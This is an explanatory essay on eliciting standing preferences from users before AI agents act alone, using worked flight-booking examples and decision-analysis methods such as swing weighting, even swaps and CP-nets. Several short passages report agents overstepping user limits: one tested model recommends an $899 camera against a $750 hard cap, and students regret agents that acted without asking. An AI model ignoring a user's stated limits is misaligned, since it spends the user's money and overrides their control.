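# Eliciting standing preferences from users before delegating to AI agents

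## What a user settles before an agent acts alone

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions for a user, such as booking and paying for a flight, negotiating a price, answering email or changing code. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer to the agent of the authority to carry out a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that responsibility and accountability are also transferred, and that the user makes roles, boundaries and intent clear. Users seldom specify this much in real requests. Someone who types "fix this bug" hasn't said which files the agent may change, and so gives it a good deal of discretion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the rules the company writes for its models, says an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling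 its effects on the real world.

An agent needs to know something about the user to act well alone. Elicitation is any way of finding out what a person wants, whether by questions, choices, examples or conversation. A standing preference is one the user gives once to guide many later decisions, which the agent then makes without asking again. Eliciting standing preferences is hard because many of those decisions will concern situations the user never thought about when giving the preference.

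A one-off instruction covers only one task. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example: "Book a flight to New York next weekend within my budget." The agent searches, compares and pays without further input from the user. But the instruction doesn't say what the budget is or how to choose if several flights fall within it. A standing preference supplies both details, for this trip and later ones.

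The other alternative is for the user to approve each step, which keeps the user in control but takes time. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. One poster supervised most of the agent's actions and said the work took several times longer than doing it alone. People post when things go wrong, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. Supervision may also miss the most serious failures. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Meanwhile, people are delegating more. An analysis by Anthropic, which Mittal and colleagues cite, found that users delegated a task to its coding agent, Claude Code, in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% that August.

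Still, users sometimes want an agent to ask for approval. Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) tried a general-purpose agent on five tasks and mostly rated the results as successful, yet some regretted that the agent had gone ahead without asking. The regret was strongest over email. Even users who had explicitly requested an action expected to give separate approval before the final step. So a user may want to settle in advance which actions the agent should never take alone.

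Payment companies already build for standing preferences. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the standards body FIDO Alliance, points out that today's payment systems assume a human at the checkout and offer little support for persistent, machine-readable consent. The *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, an open standard for purchases by agents, handles this with "open" mandates, which are signed digital records of a user's constraints, such as a budget and the permitted means of payment. An agent can later buy within those constraints with nobody present. *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a guide to the standard from the payment company Worldline, gives the example of an order to buy a particular one-way flight when its price falls below €300. This instruction is clear and easy to check, but it would also let the agent buy the ticket after the user had decided not to go.

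### Two flights

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveler who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveler would have wanted to avoid the layover but never told the agent so.

A version with numbers makes it easier to see what the traveler might have said beforehand. An agent must choose between two flights on the same route. Flight A costs $420 and takes 17 hours. Flight B costs $640 and takes 10 hours. Both are nonrefundable, and the agent cannot reach the user. (With some airlines the agent would not get this far. United Airlines announced on November 11, 2026 that it was banning AI agents from making reservations for travelers, citing security risks and possible violations of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI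 agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.)

Price and travel time are attributes, meaning features of an option that the user may care about. A standing preference about them can be a tradeoff, a threshold or a conditional preference.

A tradeoff is how much of one attribute the user would give up for a given gain in another. Flight B costs $220 more and saves 7 hours, so it charges about $31 for each hour saved. Suppose the user has said that an hour of travel is worth *w* dollars to avoid. The agent can then add the cost of the time to the fare:

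- Flight A: 420 + 17*w*
- Flight B: 640 + 10*w*

Flight B has the lower total when *w* is above 220/7, or about $31.43. A user who values an hour at $40 gets flight B ($1,040 against $1,100), and a user who values it at $25 gets flight A ($845 against $890). The tradeoff always yields an answer, which makes it attractive for an agent acting alone, but the answer's accuracy depends on *w*, and few people have such a number in mind. Asking how "important" time is won't produce one, because importance depends on how much time is at stake. Decision analysts handle this with swing weights, which measure the importance of moving an attribute from its worst to its best level within a stated range.

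A threshold is a limit that an option must meet, or a point at which the agent must stop and ask. "Never more than 14 hours" eliminates flight A, and "never more than $500" eliminates flight B. Users can state these limits more easily than they can put a dollar value on an hour, and they can check afterwards whether the agent obeyed. But a $700 limit allows both flights and doesn't settle which to buy, while setting both the 14-hour and $500 limits rules out every available flight. If the rule is "ask me before spending over $500", the agent can still buy flight A without asking, but perhaps it shouldn't, because the user may have wanted the chance to approve flight B.

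A conditional preference applies only when some other fact is true: "If I have to work the day after I land, take the shorter flight, otherwise the cheaper one." To follow it, the agent needs to know whether the user works that day, not the user's exchange rate between time and money. A meeting in the calendar for that morning points to flight B. An empty calendar is weaker evidence, because the agent can't tell a free day from a day the user forgot to fill in.

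### Situations the user never considered

However users word a standing preference, they form it by thinking about some cases, and the agent then has to apply it in others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that systems working faster than people can direct them will need to make sound decisions by default, including in unforeseen situations where no one has given an instruction or even formed a clear intention. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, similarly says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly.

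"Unforeseen" covers three rather different problems, and a method that handles one of them may do nothing for the others.

An agent can use a user's earlier answers to judge a new combination of known attributes. Suppose the user has said that an hour is worth $40 and, separately, that an overnight departure is acceptable if it saves $100. The agent then finds flight C, which leaves overnight, costs $480 and takes 11 hours. Adding $440 for the time and $100 for the lost night gives $1,020, slightly better than flight B at $1,040. This calculation assumes that the two nuisances add up and that the eleventh hour of travel is as bad as the second. If a sleepless night makes every later hour worse, flight B may be the better choice. The risk of error therefore comes as much from how the agent combines the answers as from the answers themselves.

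**A new attribute that no question covered.** An agent with a budget for activities has a free afternoon to fill in Madrid and finds a well-reviewed bullfight near the hotel and within the limit. The user answered questions about price, distance and time, but none about animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), which tests what AI models do about animal welfare when they have the authority to buy, takes its title from a booking of this sort. The agent can't settle the choice by adding up scores because it has none for animal welfare, but the user's reasons might help. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) presents preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons, which makes a preference evidence of these but a poor final target. On that view, the agent could infer something about bullfights from a user's remark about avoiding meat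 for the animals' sake, but not from dollar amounts alone.

**A change in the user's circumstances or wishes.** In March the user says to take the cheapest flight, whatever the hours. In September the user has a knee operation, and in October the agent books flight A. The options are familiar and the record of the user's answer is accurate, but the answer is out of date. Sometimes the agent could find a sign of the change, such as a hospital appointment in the calendar. Often there will be none, because people can come to dislike long flights without any event that an agent could observe.

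Evidence about new combinations is easily mistaken for evidence about all three. Ellis and Huang, for example, tested AI agents on choices between lotteries that closely resembled the ones their human subjects had already faced, with slightly different amounts and within a single session. Good predictions in that test are encouraging for flight C but have little bearing on the bullfight or the knee.

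### What people say, what they choose and what they stand by

An agent can learn about its user from stated preferences, which are what the user says they want, and from revealed preferences, which are what the user's choices imply they want. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, only revealed preferences refer to immediate, actual choices. The two can disagree, as when a user says that comfort comes first but has booked five of the cheapest flights on the market.

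Past bookings don't establish what a user prefers, even though the user paid real money for them. Gabriel describes a technical version of this problem, in which any observed behavior would be the best thing to do under many different goals. The user may like saving money, an employer may have capped the fare, or the booking site may have sorted by price and the user took the top result. Even if price and hours were the only factors, a single choice of flight A over flight B would show only that this user values an hour at no more than about $31. Gabriel adds that behavior is informative only about choices people actually face, so it gives the least guidance in rare situations such as emergencies, which are often the ones that matter.

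A user can state a preference about a situation that may never have arisen, such as "Get me home by whatever means if my mother is ill." Ellis and Huang note that a statement can in principle be as precise as the user likes, but in practice people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their answers may also change with the wording of the question (a framing effect), or they may form a preference while answering rather than recalling one (a constructed preference).

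Whatever the source, someone has to judge whether the agent got it right, and there are two measures of success.

One way to judge an agent is by whether it did what the user would have chosen at the time. Researchers can measure this by having people make a set of decisions themselves and counting the share that an agent predicts correctly, which Ellis and Huang call the match rate. But *Debiasing or regularisation?*, a discussion of "true preference" in behavioral economics, notes that people's actual choices are systematically inconsistent and vary with features of the situation that have no plausible bearing on their welfare. An agent with a perfect match rate would reproduce those inconsistencies and variations.

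The other test is whether the agent did what the user endorses after reflection. Askell and colleagues apply a similar test to dependence on AI, accepting the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Gabriel discusses the related idea of informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were rational and informed. He objects that somebody has to correct the preferences they observe, which is no longer purely a matter of evidence. Asking the real user to think again avoids some of this problem, but only if the user doesn't yet know how the trip went. A traveler whose long layover turned into a pleasant afternoon will forgive the choice of flight A, and one who missed a connection won't, though the agent made the same decision on the same information.

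The measures can give different answers for the two flights. Suppose the user, booking alone on a phone at midnight with the results sorted by price, would have picked flight A without much thought. On a quiet morning before the trip, comparing the itineraries side by side, the same user would say that $220 is a fair price for arriving able to enjoy the first day. An agent that books flight A would then match the user's choice but not their judgment, which favors flight B. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same general point about clicking a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect what they value.

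Reflection looks like the better standard for most purposes, since users settle things in advance partly to avoid making decisions on a phone at midnight. It is also easier to abuse. An agent that may overrule what its user would choose, on the grounds that the user would thank it later, has room for a great deal of paternalism, and Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. The match rate is cruder but harder to manipulate. Neither measure captures the complaint of the students who liked the result but wished the agent had asked.

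### How few questions a user will answer

Users won't sit through the long interview that would make much of this easier. Suppose a flight has ten attributes, including price. If the user's tradeoffs are perfectly consistent, nine questions are enough, each comparing price with one other attribute. But if every answer could also depend on whether the trip is for work, whether children are coming, and whether the employer pays, each question needs eight versions, for a total of 72. That total covers only flights and doesn't include any questions about thresholds. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a critical review of preference elicitation in health policy, concludes that constructing complete and consistent rankings places "enormous cognitive burdens" on the people who have to do it.

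Subjects in Ellis and Huang's experiment made two sets of 13 choices, each between two lotteries, with a short break after every six questions to reduce fatigue. They were volunteers who earned an average of $12 for about 27 minutes, whereas someone who has just installed an AI travel agent isn't paid to answer questions and wants to book a ticket. Two of a subject's choices were enough, however, for an AI agent to predict the later ones as well as it could from the subject's own written instructions. But lotteries have few attributes, and choosing between them doesn't involve concerns such as bad knees or bullfights, as planning a trip can.

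Even a more patient user would leave some preferences unstated. Askell and colleagues describe background standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals, such as a programmer's wish that the agent keep to the language the code is already in. General questions tend to miss these standards, so the few questions a user will tolerate have to be specific and concern something that could change what the agent does. For the two flights, the agent needs to know only whether seven hours are worth $220 to the user, because valuing an hour at $45 or at $60 leads to the same choice.

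## How decision analysts measure tradeoffs

Knowing whether seven hours are worth $220 settles one booking, but the next two flights will differ by a different number of hours and dollars, and one of them may be refundable. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways at once, try to measure tradeoffs so that one set of answers covers many such comparisons. *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993), a textbook first published in 1976, describes how a person can systematically examine conflicting objectives. Much of the work since then uses a simple formula.

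### The additive value model

The formula gives each option a score on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x is an option, such as a flight, and x₁, x₂ and so on are its levels on the attributes. Each function v turns a level into a value between 0, for the worst level in a stated range, and 1, for the best. The weights add up to 1. (They aren't dollar amounts, unlike the price of an hour, *w*, in the earlier calculation.)

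Suppose the user's flights cost between $300 and $900, take between 8 and 20 hours, and are either refundable or not. If every dollar matters equally and so does every hour, a $420 fare has a value of (900 − 420)/600 = 0.8, and a 17-hour journey has a value of (20 − 17)/12 = 0.25. A refundable ticket has a value of 1, and a nonrefundable one has a value of 0.

The same formula can handle far more than three attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a model with 134 attributes that helped the US Air Force compare 43 possible systems. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service manual, the result is the choice a person should make if they are consistent with preferences they stated earlier. This is close to what an agent with standing preferences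 has to work out. But the guide also warns that such models rarely capture every nuance and should assist a decision maker, who is absent when an agent acts alone.

Adding up scores makes sense only if the user's tradeoffs among any of the attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest, a condition called mutual preferential independence. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more attributes, an additive model of someone's preferences exists if and only if this condition holds.

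Travel preferences can easily violate this condition. Suppose a user would pay $50 to avoid an hour in an ordinary seat but only $10 to avoid an hour in a lie-flat bed. In ordinary seats, the user prefers flight B to flight A, because B saves seven hours, worth $350, and costs only $220 more. If the user has vouchers for a bed on either flight at no extra cost, saving seven hours is worth only $70, and the user prefers A. No set of weights can reproduce both choices, because the bed adds the same amount to both flights' totals and so can't change which is higher.

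If a user in an interview won't answer because "it depends" on something else, that is a warning sign, and the Government Analysis Function tells analysts not to ignore it. Redefining the attributes often fixes the problem. Here, the agent could replace travel time with "hours in a seat" and count each hour in bed as a fifth of an hour in a seat.

Repeated decisions cause a similar problem. In *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers pizza to steak but would rather have pizza today and steak tomorrow than pizza on both days. An agent that scores each dinner separately would follow the stated preference and order pizza every night, even though the user would prefer some variety.

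### Swing weighting

The weights have to come from the user. In swing weighting, the analyst describes the worst flight the ranges allow, a nonrefundable 20-hour flight that costs $900, and asks which one attribute the user would improve from its worst level to its best.

Suppose the user picks time. The swing from 20 hours to 8 gets 100 points, and the user rates the other swings against it, giving 80 points to cutting the fare from $900 to $300 and 20 to making the ticket refundable. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for time, 0.4 for price and 0.1 for refundability.

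| | Price (weight 0.4) | Time (weight 0.5) | Refundability (weight 0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A: $420, 17 hours | 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.320 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.445 |
| Flight B: $640, 10 hours | 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.173 | 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.417 | 0 | 0.590 |

Flight B wins, but the totals don't show that it is a third better than flight A, because zero only marks the worst possible flight within the ranges. Differences between totals are meaningful, and we can use the weights to convert them into money. Twelve hours are worth 0.5, so one hour is worth about 0.0417. Six hundred dollars are worth 0.4, so one dollar is worth about 0.00067. An hour is therefore worth $62.50, refundability is worth $150, and flight B is better by the equivalent of $217.50.

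People who rate importance directly tend to forget the ranges. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the British government's guidance on appraising policies, gives the example of a family choosing a car. The family would call safety very important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety should have little weight in the choice. Edwards, who introduced a weighting technique called SMART in 1977, later wrote with Barron that the technique was "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote the remark and add that their students say they understand swing weights and then go back to rating importance. Someone setting up a travel app is unlikely to do better without help.

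An agent should also store each weight with its range, or store the dollar amounts instead. Suppose it later searches a route where flights take between 8 and 14 hours. The time swing is now half as large, so it gets 50 points, and the weights become 0.53 for price, 0.33 for time and 0.13 for refundability. An hour is still worth $62.50. If the agent kept the old weights with the new range, it would value an hour at $125, even though the user's preferences hadn't changed.

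The guide also distinguishes ranges fixed in advance from ranges set by the best and worst available options. Standing preferences need ranges fixed in advance because the options are not yet known.

Many users will find it easier to rank the swings than to rate them, and the Government Analysis Function notes that rankings are also much more repeatable. With a shortcut called SMARTER, the user gives only the ranking, and a formula averages all the sets of weights that fit that order. If time ranks first, price second and refundability third, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and an hour is valued at $110. The user answers fewer questions, but the dollar value of an hour then depends mostly on the formula.

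### Asking for the price directly

A more basic problem with swing weighting is that no choice a person makes would show whether one improvement is 80% as large as another. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Machina, who wrote that if he were asked to compare improvements this way, he would ask what the question meant.

In a matching question, the analyst describes two options, leaves one number blank and asks the user to fill it in so that the two are equally good. For example, the analyst might say, "One flight costs $420 and takes 17 hours. Another takes 10 hours. What fare would make it exactly as good?" If the user answers $595, the user values the seven hours saved at $175, or $25 an hour. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a value trade-off.

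An analyst can check the answer by reversing the question, as *The effect of bi-criteria conflict on matching-elicited preferences* explains. The analyst sets the fare for the 10-hour flight at $595 and asks what fare would make the 17-hour flight equally good. A consistent user would say $420, but in practice the two answers differ systematically. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) found, with 336 participants, that the analyst's choice of reference attribute also matters.

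Matching can also produce weights. If the user prices refundability at $150, as before, the three swings are worth $600 for price, $300 for time and $150 for refundability, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. Flight A now scores 0.529 and flight B 0.486.

Pricing every attribute in money is convenient for an agent that buys things, but it requires another assumption besides independence. Smith and Dyer point out that analysts usually assume someone would pay the same amount for an improvement however much money is already involved. In their example, a doctor choosing between jobs might pay more to live in San Francisco if her salary were higher. Even for a user with simple tastes, the value of refundability depends on the ticket price. If there is a one-in-four chance that the trip will be canceled, refundability is worth about $75 on a $300 ticket, $150 on a $600 ticket, and $225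 on a $900 ticket. An agent would do better to replace refundability with "money lost if the trip is canceled" and ask how likely cancellation is.

### When the two answers disagree

The same user has now valued an hour at $62.50 and at $25. The agent books flight B if it uses the first figure and flight A if it uses the second.

Small errors in the swing weights can't explain this. If the user had given time 90 points, an hour would be worth $56.25 and flight B would still win. The points for time would have to fall to about 50 before flight A won. An agent that checked its work by asking the swing question again might well get a similar answer and book flight B with confidence, so it would need to ask a different kind of question to expose the conflict.

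*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, an experiment with 200 people, suggests that such conflicts are common. The subjects used four methods to weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. Swing weights were quite consistent internally and agreed fairly well with weights from direct ratios of importance. Pricing the attributes in money gave different results from the other methods, but its weights came closest to those of managers at the US Department of Energy. Agreement with managers is an odd test of what a traveler wants, so I wouldn't conclude that the $25 answer is right. But the experiment shows that a method can be consistent, and even agree with another method, while missing something that a third would pick up. The paper recommends combining careful tradeoff questions with pricing.

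The user may have rated time as important without picturing the range, or both answers may be right because some hours are worse than others. Suppose the user would pay $25 to avoid each hour between 8 and 17, but $175 to avoid each of the last three, because they mean a second night without sleep. The whole swing from 20 hours to 8 is then worth $750, as the swing weights implied. But the seven hours that separate the two flights are worth only $175, so the user should get flight A. The straight-line values overstated the worth of those seven hours because they averaged the discomfort of the last three hours over all twelve.

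Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a method called a standard sequence, which uses a fixed amount of one attribute as a yardstick for another. For example, an analyst asks how short a flight would have to be for the user to pay $175 more for it than for a 20-hour flight. Suppose the user says 19 hours. The analyst then repeats the question starting from each new answer, and the user says 18, then 17, then 10. Each reduction is worth $175 to the user, though the last is seven hours and the others are one hour each.

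Most analysts use an easier question and ask which travel time is halfway in value between the best and the worst. Smith and Dyer show that this relies on a further condition, difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. In their example, someone values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length and a term for consumption. These preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. The correct midpoint for the additive model is 0.447, so a model built on the natural answers can rank lives in the wrong order. For flights, the equivalent check is to ask whether saving an hour matters just as much on a cheap ticket as on an expensive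 one.

Whatever the cause of a conflict, the agent can ask the user about it: "Your answers suggest you would pay up to $437 to arrive seven hours sooner. Is that right?" This takes one more question and some arithmetic. Every elicitation should include this check, because an agent acting alone skips the stage at which people normally catch these mistakes. Analysts following the British supplement check that the final ranking fits what the group expected, and then vary the weights. In its worked example, raising the largest weight from 50% to 60% swaps the top two options. An agent can run a similar check during setup by ranking a few sample flights and asking whether the user would book the top one.

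### Even swaps

A user can sometimes settle a choice without assigning weights to attributes. *Even Swaps* (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020; first published 1998) starts with someone who wants the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco and only has to compare fares. Its method makes harder choices almost as easy by equalizing the options on one attribute after another.

For the two flights, one swap is enough. The user imagines that flight A takes 10 hours, like flight B, and says what fare would make this imaginary flight as good as the real flight A. The answer is $595, as in the matching question. Both flights now take 10 hours, so the user can ignore time and compare fares. Since $595 is less than $640, the user should take flight A.

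Bouyssou and Pirlot work through a larger case, in which a consultant compares five offices on commuting time, access for clients, services, size and rent. One office is worse than another in almost every respect and no better in any, so he drops it. He drops a second because its only advantage is $50 a month in rent. He then uses four swaps to compare the other three. For instance, he decides that having another 8% of his clients nearby would make up for five more minutes of commuting, and that 250 more square feet are worth $250 a month. After the swaps, one office is better than the only other one left on both remaining attributes.

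With this method, the user judges only the tradeoffs that bear on the choice at hand. In theory it doesn't need an additive model, but Bhattacharjya and Kephart point out in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps* that without one the user has to keep every attribute in mind during each swap. Its weakness for standing preferences is that it produces a choice, not a model of the user's preferences, so if a sixth office comes on the market, the consultant has to answer a new round of questions. An agent could save the answers from each swap and reuse them, but it would then rely on the same independence assumptions as the additive model.

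### The standard gamble

So far we have assumed the agent knows exactly how long each flight takes. With a tight connection, the user might miss the next flight, so the choice also depends on their attitude to risk. Keeney and Raiffa use "value function" for preferences among certain outcomes and "utility function" for preferences under uncertainty.

The standard gamble measures utility by asking a user to choose between a certain outcome and a risky one. Suppose the certain outcome is a 14-hour flight, and the risky one is a connection that gets the user there in 8 hours if they make it and 20 if they don't. The analyst varies the chance of making the connection until the user has no preference between the two options. If that happens at 80%, and utility runs from 0 for 20 hours to 1 for 8 hours, the 14-hour flight has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

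An agent can now judge other risks. A connection that works 60% of the time takes 12.8 hours on average, so an agent that only counted hours would choose it over the guaranteed 14-hour flight. But for this user, the connection has a utility of 0.6, which is lower than the flight's, so the agent should book the flight.

The 80% can reflect how the traveler values flight time as well as caution about risk. The traveler who values each of the last three hours at $175 and each of the others at $25 would place a 14-hour flight 80% of the way from worst to best, and so could give the same answer without minding risk. To separate the two, the analyst also needs the value function. The question is also hard to answer, because the user has to imagine small changes in probability and care about them.

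### Choosing between pairs

Picking one of two flights is easier than naming a fare or a probability, but each choice reveals less. Choosing flight A over flight B showed only that the user valued an hour at no more than about $31. If the same user would pay $560 for a 10-hour flight over $420 for a 17-hour one, an hour is worth at least $20 to them. Together, the two choices put the value between $20 and about $31. More choices can narrow that range, especially if an algorithm picks the pairs.

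Some methods build a whole model this way. According to 1000minds' *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, people choose between pairs of imaginary options that involve a tradeoff between two attributes, and PAPRIKA converts their choices into weights. The company, which sells software based on the method, says that questions about two attributes are usually enough, though users can go on to three or more. Two may be too few for travel, because a user who compares price and hours with everything else held equal can't show that a bed would change their answer.

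In conjoint analysis, a method common in market research, people choose between complete options that differ in several attributes at once, and a statistical model finds the weights that best fit their choices. These decisions are more like real bookings, and the model can include combinations of attributes, such as a long trip with a bed. But the method needs many more choices, so researchers often pool answers from many people. An agent could use the pooled weights as a first guess about a new user, but that user may not be much like the average traveler.

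### New flights and missing attributes

If independence holds, a few answers are enough to score every combination of the attributes within their ranges, which is the main advantage of measuring tradeoffs over collecting instructions for each trip. For example, the user may never have thought about a refundable 12-hour flight for $700, but the swing weights give it a score of 0.567, slightly below flight B.

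Leaving an attribute out of the model has the same effect on the score as assuming the user is indifferent to it. Flight C from earlier leaves overnight, costs $480 and takes 11 hours. On price, time and refundability it scores 0.655 and easily beats flight B. But this user would want $100 off to accept an overnight departure, which lowers the score to 0.588, just below flight B's 0.590. Without that attribute, the agent would have booked flight C and had no sign that anything was missing.

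More careful weighting can't make up for an objective the user left out, because the omission happens before the weighting starts. In *Generating Objectives: Can Decision Makers Articulate What They Want?*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) note that analysts have long considered identifying objectives a critical step in good decisions. The formula also doesn't reflect changes since the user answered, such as a knee operation.

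Even with the right attributes, the additive model lets a good enough score on one make up for a terrible score on another. At $25 an hour, a 30-hour journey for $90 costs the equivalent of $840 and ranks above flight A, at $845. Thirty hours is far outside the range the user considered, and the agent has no reason to think that the user would pay only as much to avoid the twenty-ninth hour as the ninth. The Government Analysis Function lets analysts set absolute limits and remove any option that breaks them before scoring the rest.

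## Thresholds and conditional preferences as rules

People setting up an AI travel agent are more likely to type a rule, such as "nothing over $600" or "nonstop if I'm working the next day", than to complete a swing weighting exercise. A rule takes seconds to write, and software can often check it without knowing what an hour of the user's time is worth. But rules exclude options the user would have liked, and they often don't determine which of the remaining options is best.

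### One number, three meanings

A user who tells an agent "$600" for a flight could mean a hard limit, a target or a trigger for asking.

If $600 is a hard limit, flight B is out at $640, and the agent buys flight A at $420.

If $600 is a target, a fare at that level is good enough, and savings below it don't matter much. Flight A's extra savings then count for little, and flight B is only $40 over the target. Paying $40 to save seven hours is about $5.70 an hour, so most users would want flight B.

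If $600 is a trigger, the agent could buy flight A at once or ask about flight B, and the number doesn't settle which.

*ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping agents, separates some of these meanings. Its simulated requests give a budget as a cap, an approximate figure ("around" some amount) or an explicit range. A cap sets only an upper bound, whereas "around" and a range describe how much the shopper wants to spend, so a basket can fail by being too cheap. The test also applies the budget to the final bill, after coupons and delivery fees. Fees matter for flights too, since a $580 fare with a $45 bag fee breaks a $600 limit on the total but not on the fare. An agent can clear up most of this by asking whether the limit is firm and whether it includes fees.

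### What a hard limit costs

For the user whose swing weights implied a value of $62.50 per hour, flight B is better by $217.50. Under a $600 cap, the agent would still choose flight A, because flight B is $40 over.

With flight A as the alternative, this user should be willing to pay up to $857.50 for the ten-hour flight. Someone who values an hour at $25 should pay at most $595 for it, so the $600 cap wouldn't rule out any price they should accept. The right maximum also changes with the alternatives. If flight A sold out and the next option cost $560 and took 20 hours, the first user should be willing to pay up to $1,185 for a ten-hour flight. People who write "never over $600" are probably picturing a typical trip, and the cap will be wrong for many other trips.

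A cap is still the right tool when the user could run out of money. If the user has $600 in the bank, spending a dollar beyond that may cause an overdraft or a late rent payment, which makes that dollar worth far more than the ones before it. A fixed exchange rate between dollars and hours doesn't account for this.

Caps also protect against deception. A fake listing might offer a two-hour flight for $1,100. An agent that values each hour at $62.50 would choose it over both real flights because of the time it appears to save. A $600 cap stops the purchase whether or not the agent detects the fake.

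Irreversible harm is another good reason for a hard limit. An agent that tidies a user's files might reasonably judge that an old folder is worthless. If it is wrong and there is no backup, the user can't get the folder back. A rule such as "Never delete anything outside Downloads" gives up some convenience to prevent that.

A cap can also help users who are unsure of their tradeoffs, like the traveler who valued an hour at $62.50 by one method and $25 by another. For flights A and B, a cap gives this traveler little protection. If the agent buys flight B and $25 was correct, the user loses $45, but if the cap forces flight A and $62.50 was correct, the user loses $217.50. A cap is more useful when the options are further apart. For a flight that saves 22 hours, the two values would justify paying an extra $1,375 or $550, and a cap stops the agent from spending the larger sum because of one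 unreliable answer.

A spending cap doesn't help if the agent ignores it. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a test of how agents keep track of users' needs over a conversation, a user shopping for a camera has an absolute maximum of $750. One model recommended the only camera below that price, at $679. Another recommended a Fujifilm listed at $899 and suggested buying it used or refurbished. These are single conversations, but they show why ordinary code should enforce the cap too, by comparing the final price with the limit and blocking any payment that exceeds it.

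### Conditional preferences, all else equal

An agent can use a cap to reject options, but it needs preferences to choose among the rest. People often state these preferences conditionally. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, organizes such statements so that software can reason with them.

In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011; first published 2004) start by asking the user which other attributes, called parents, affect their preference about a given attribute. The user then says which value of that attribute they prefer for every combination of the parents' values. For example, if the user's preferred departure time depends on whether the flight is nonstop, "number of stops" is a parent of "departure time", and the user gives one preference for nonstop flights and one for flights with a stop.

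Each statement applies only when all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He was comparing tables of similar height, wood and price, not claiming that any round table was better than any square one.

Suppose a user makes three statements:

- I prefer nonstop flights to one-stop flights.
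- If the flight is nonstop, I prefer morning to evening.
- If the flight has one stop, I prefer evening to morning.

There are four kinds of flight to rank. The preference for mornings on nonstop flights puts nonstop morning above nonstop evening. The preference for evenings on one-stop flights puts one-stop evening above one-stop morning. To link these two pairs, we can hold the departure time fixed at evening and use the general preference for nonstop flights, which puts nonstop evening above one-stop evening. The full ranking is:

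nonstop morning > nonstop evening > one-stop evening > one-stop morning

There are 24 ways to rank four flights, and this is the only one that fits all three statements. Boutilier and colleagues get the same structure from a choice of soup and wine, and find it somewhat surprising that so little information is enough. The user never compared stops with departure times, yet the ranking places a nonstop flight at the wrong time above a one-stop flight at the right time. This is because violating a preference about a parent in a CP-net is worse than violating one about its child.

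Users may not realize what a stated preference commits them to. Someone who said "nonstop is better" while picturing morning flights might still want the one-stop evening flight if the nonstop one lands at 4 a.m. An agent can catch the problem by showing the user the whole ranking during setup and asking whether it looks right.

CP-nets are especially good for finding the best possible option. In *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011; first published 2006) describe a traveler flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. The traveler cares about the day, airline, departure time, stops and ticket class. Each has two possibilities, which makes 32 possible flights, but eight statements cover the traveler's preferences. For example, the traveler smokes, so prefers a stopover on day flights, but would rather fly direct at night, when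 sleeping.

To find the best flight, software starts with the attributes whose preferred values don't depend on any others, then works down through the rest, choosing the preferred value of each. The best flight leaves the day before the conference, in the morning, on British Airways, with a stop in Europe and a business-class seat. If only night flights are available, the software fixes that value and repeats the process, and the best flight is now a direct one in economy. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

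### What conditional preferences leave undecided

A cheap nonstop flight isn't always available, so an agent often has to choose between an expensive nonstop flight and a cheap one-stop flight. Suppose the user prefers nonstop flights to one-stop flights and cheap flights to expensive ones, all else equal. These preferences put a cheap nonstop flight first and an expensive one-stop flight last, but they don't rank the other two, because each is better in one respect. This is true whether the nonstop flight costs $20 more or $2,000 more.

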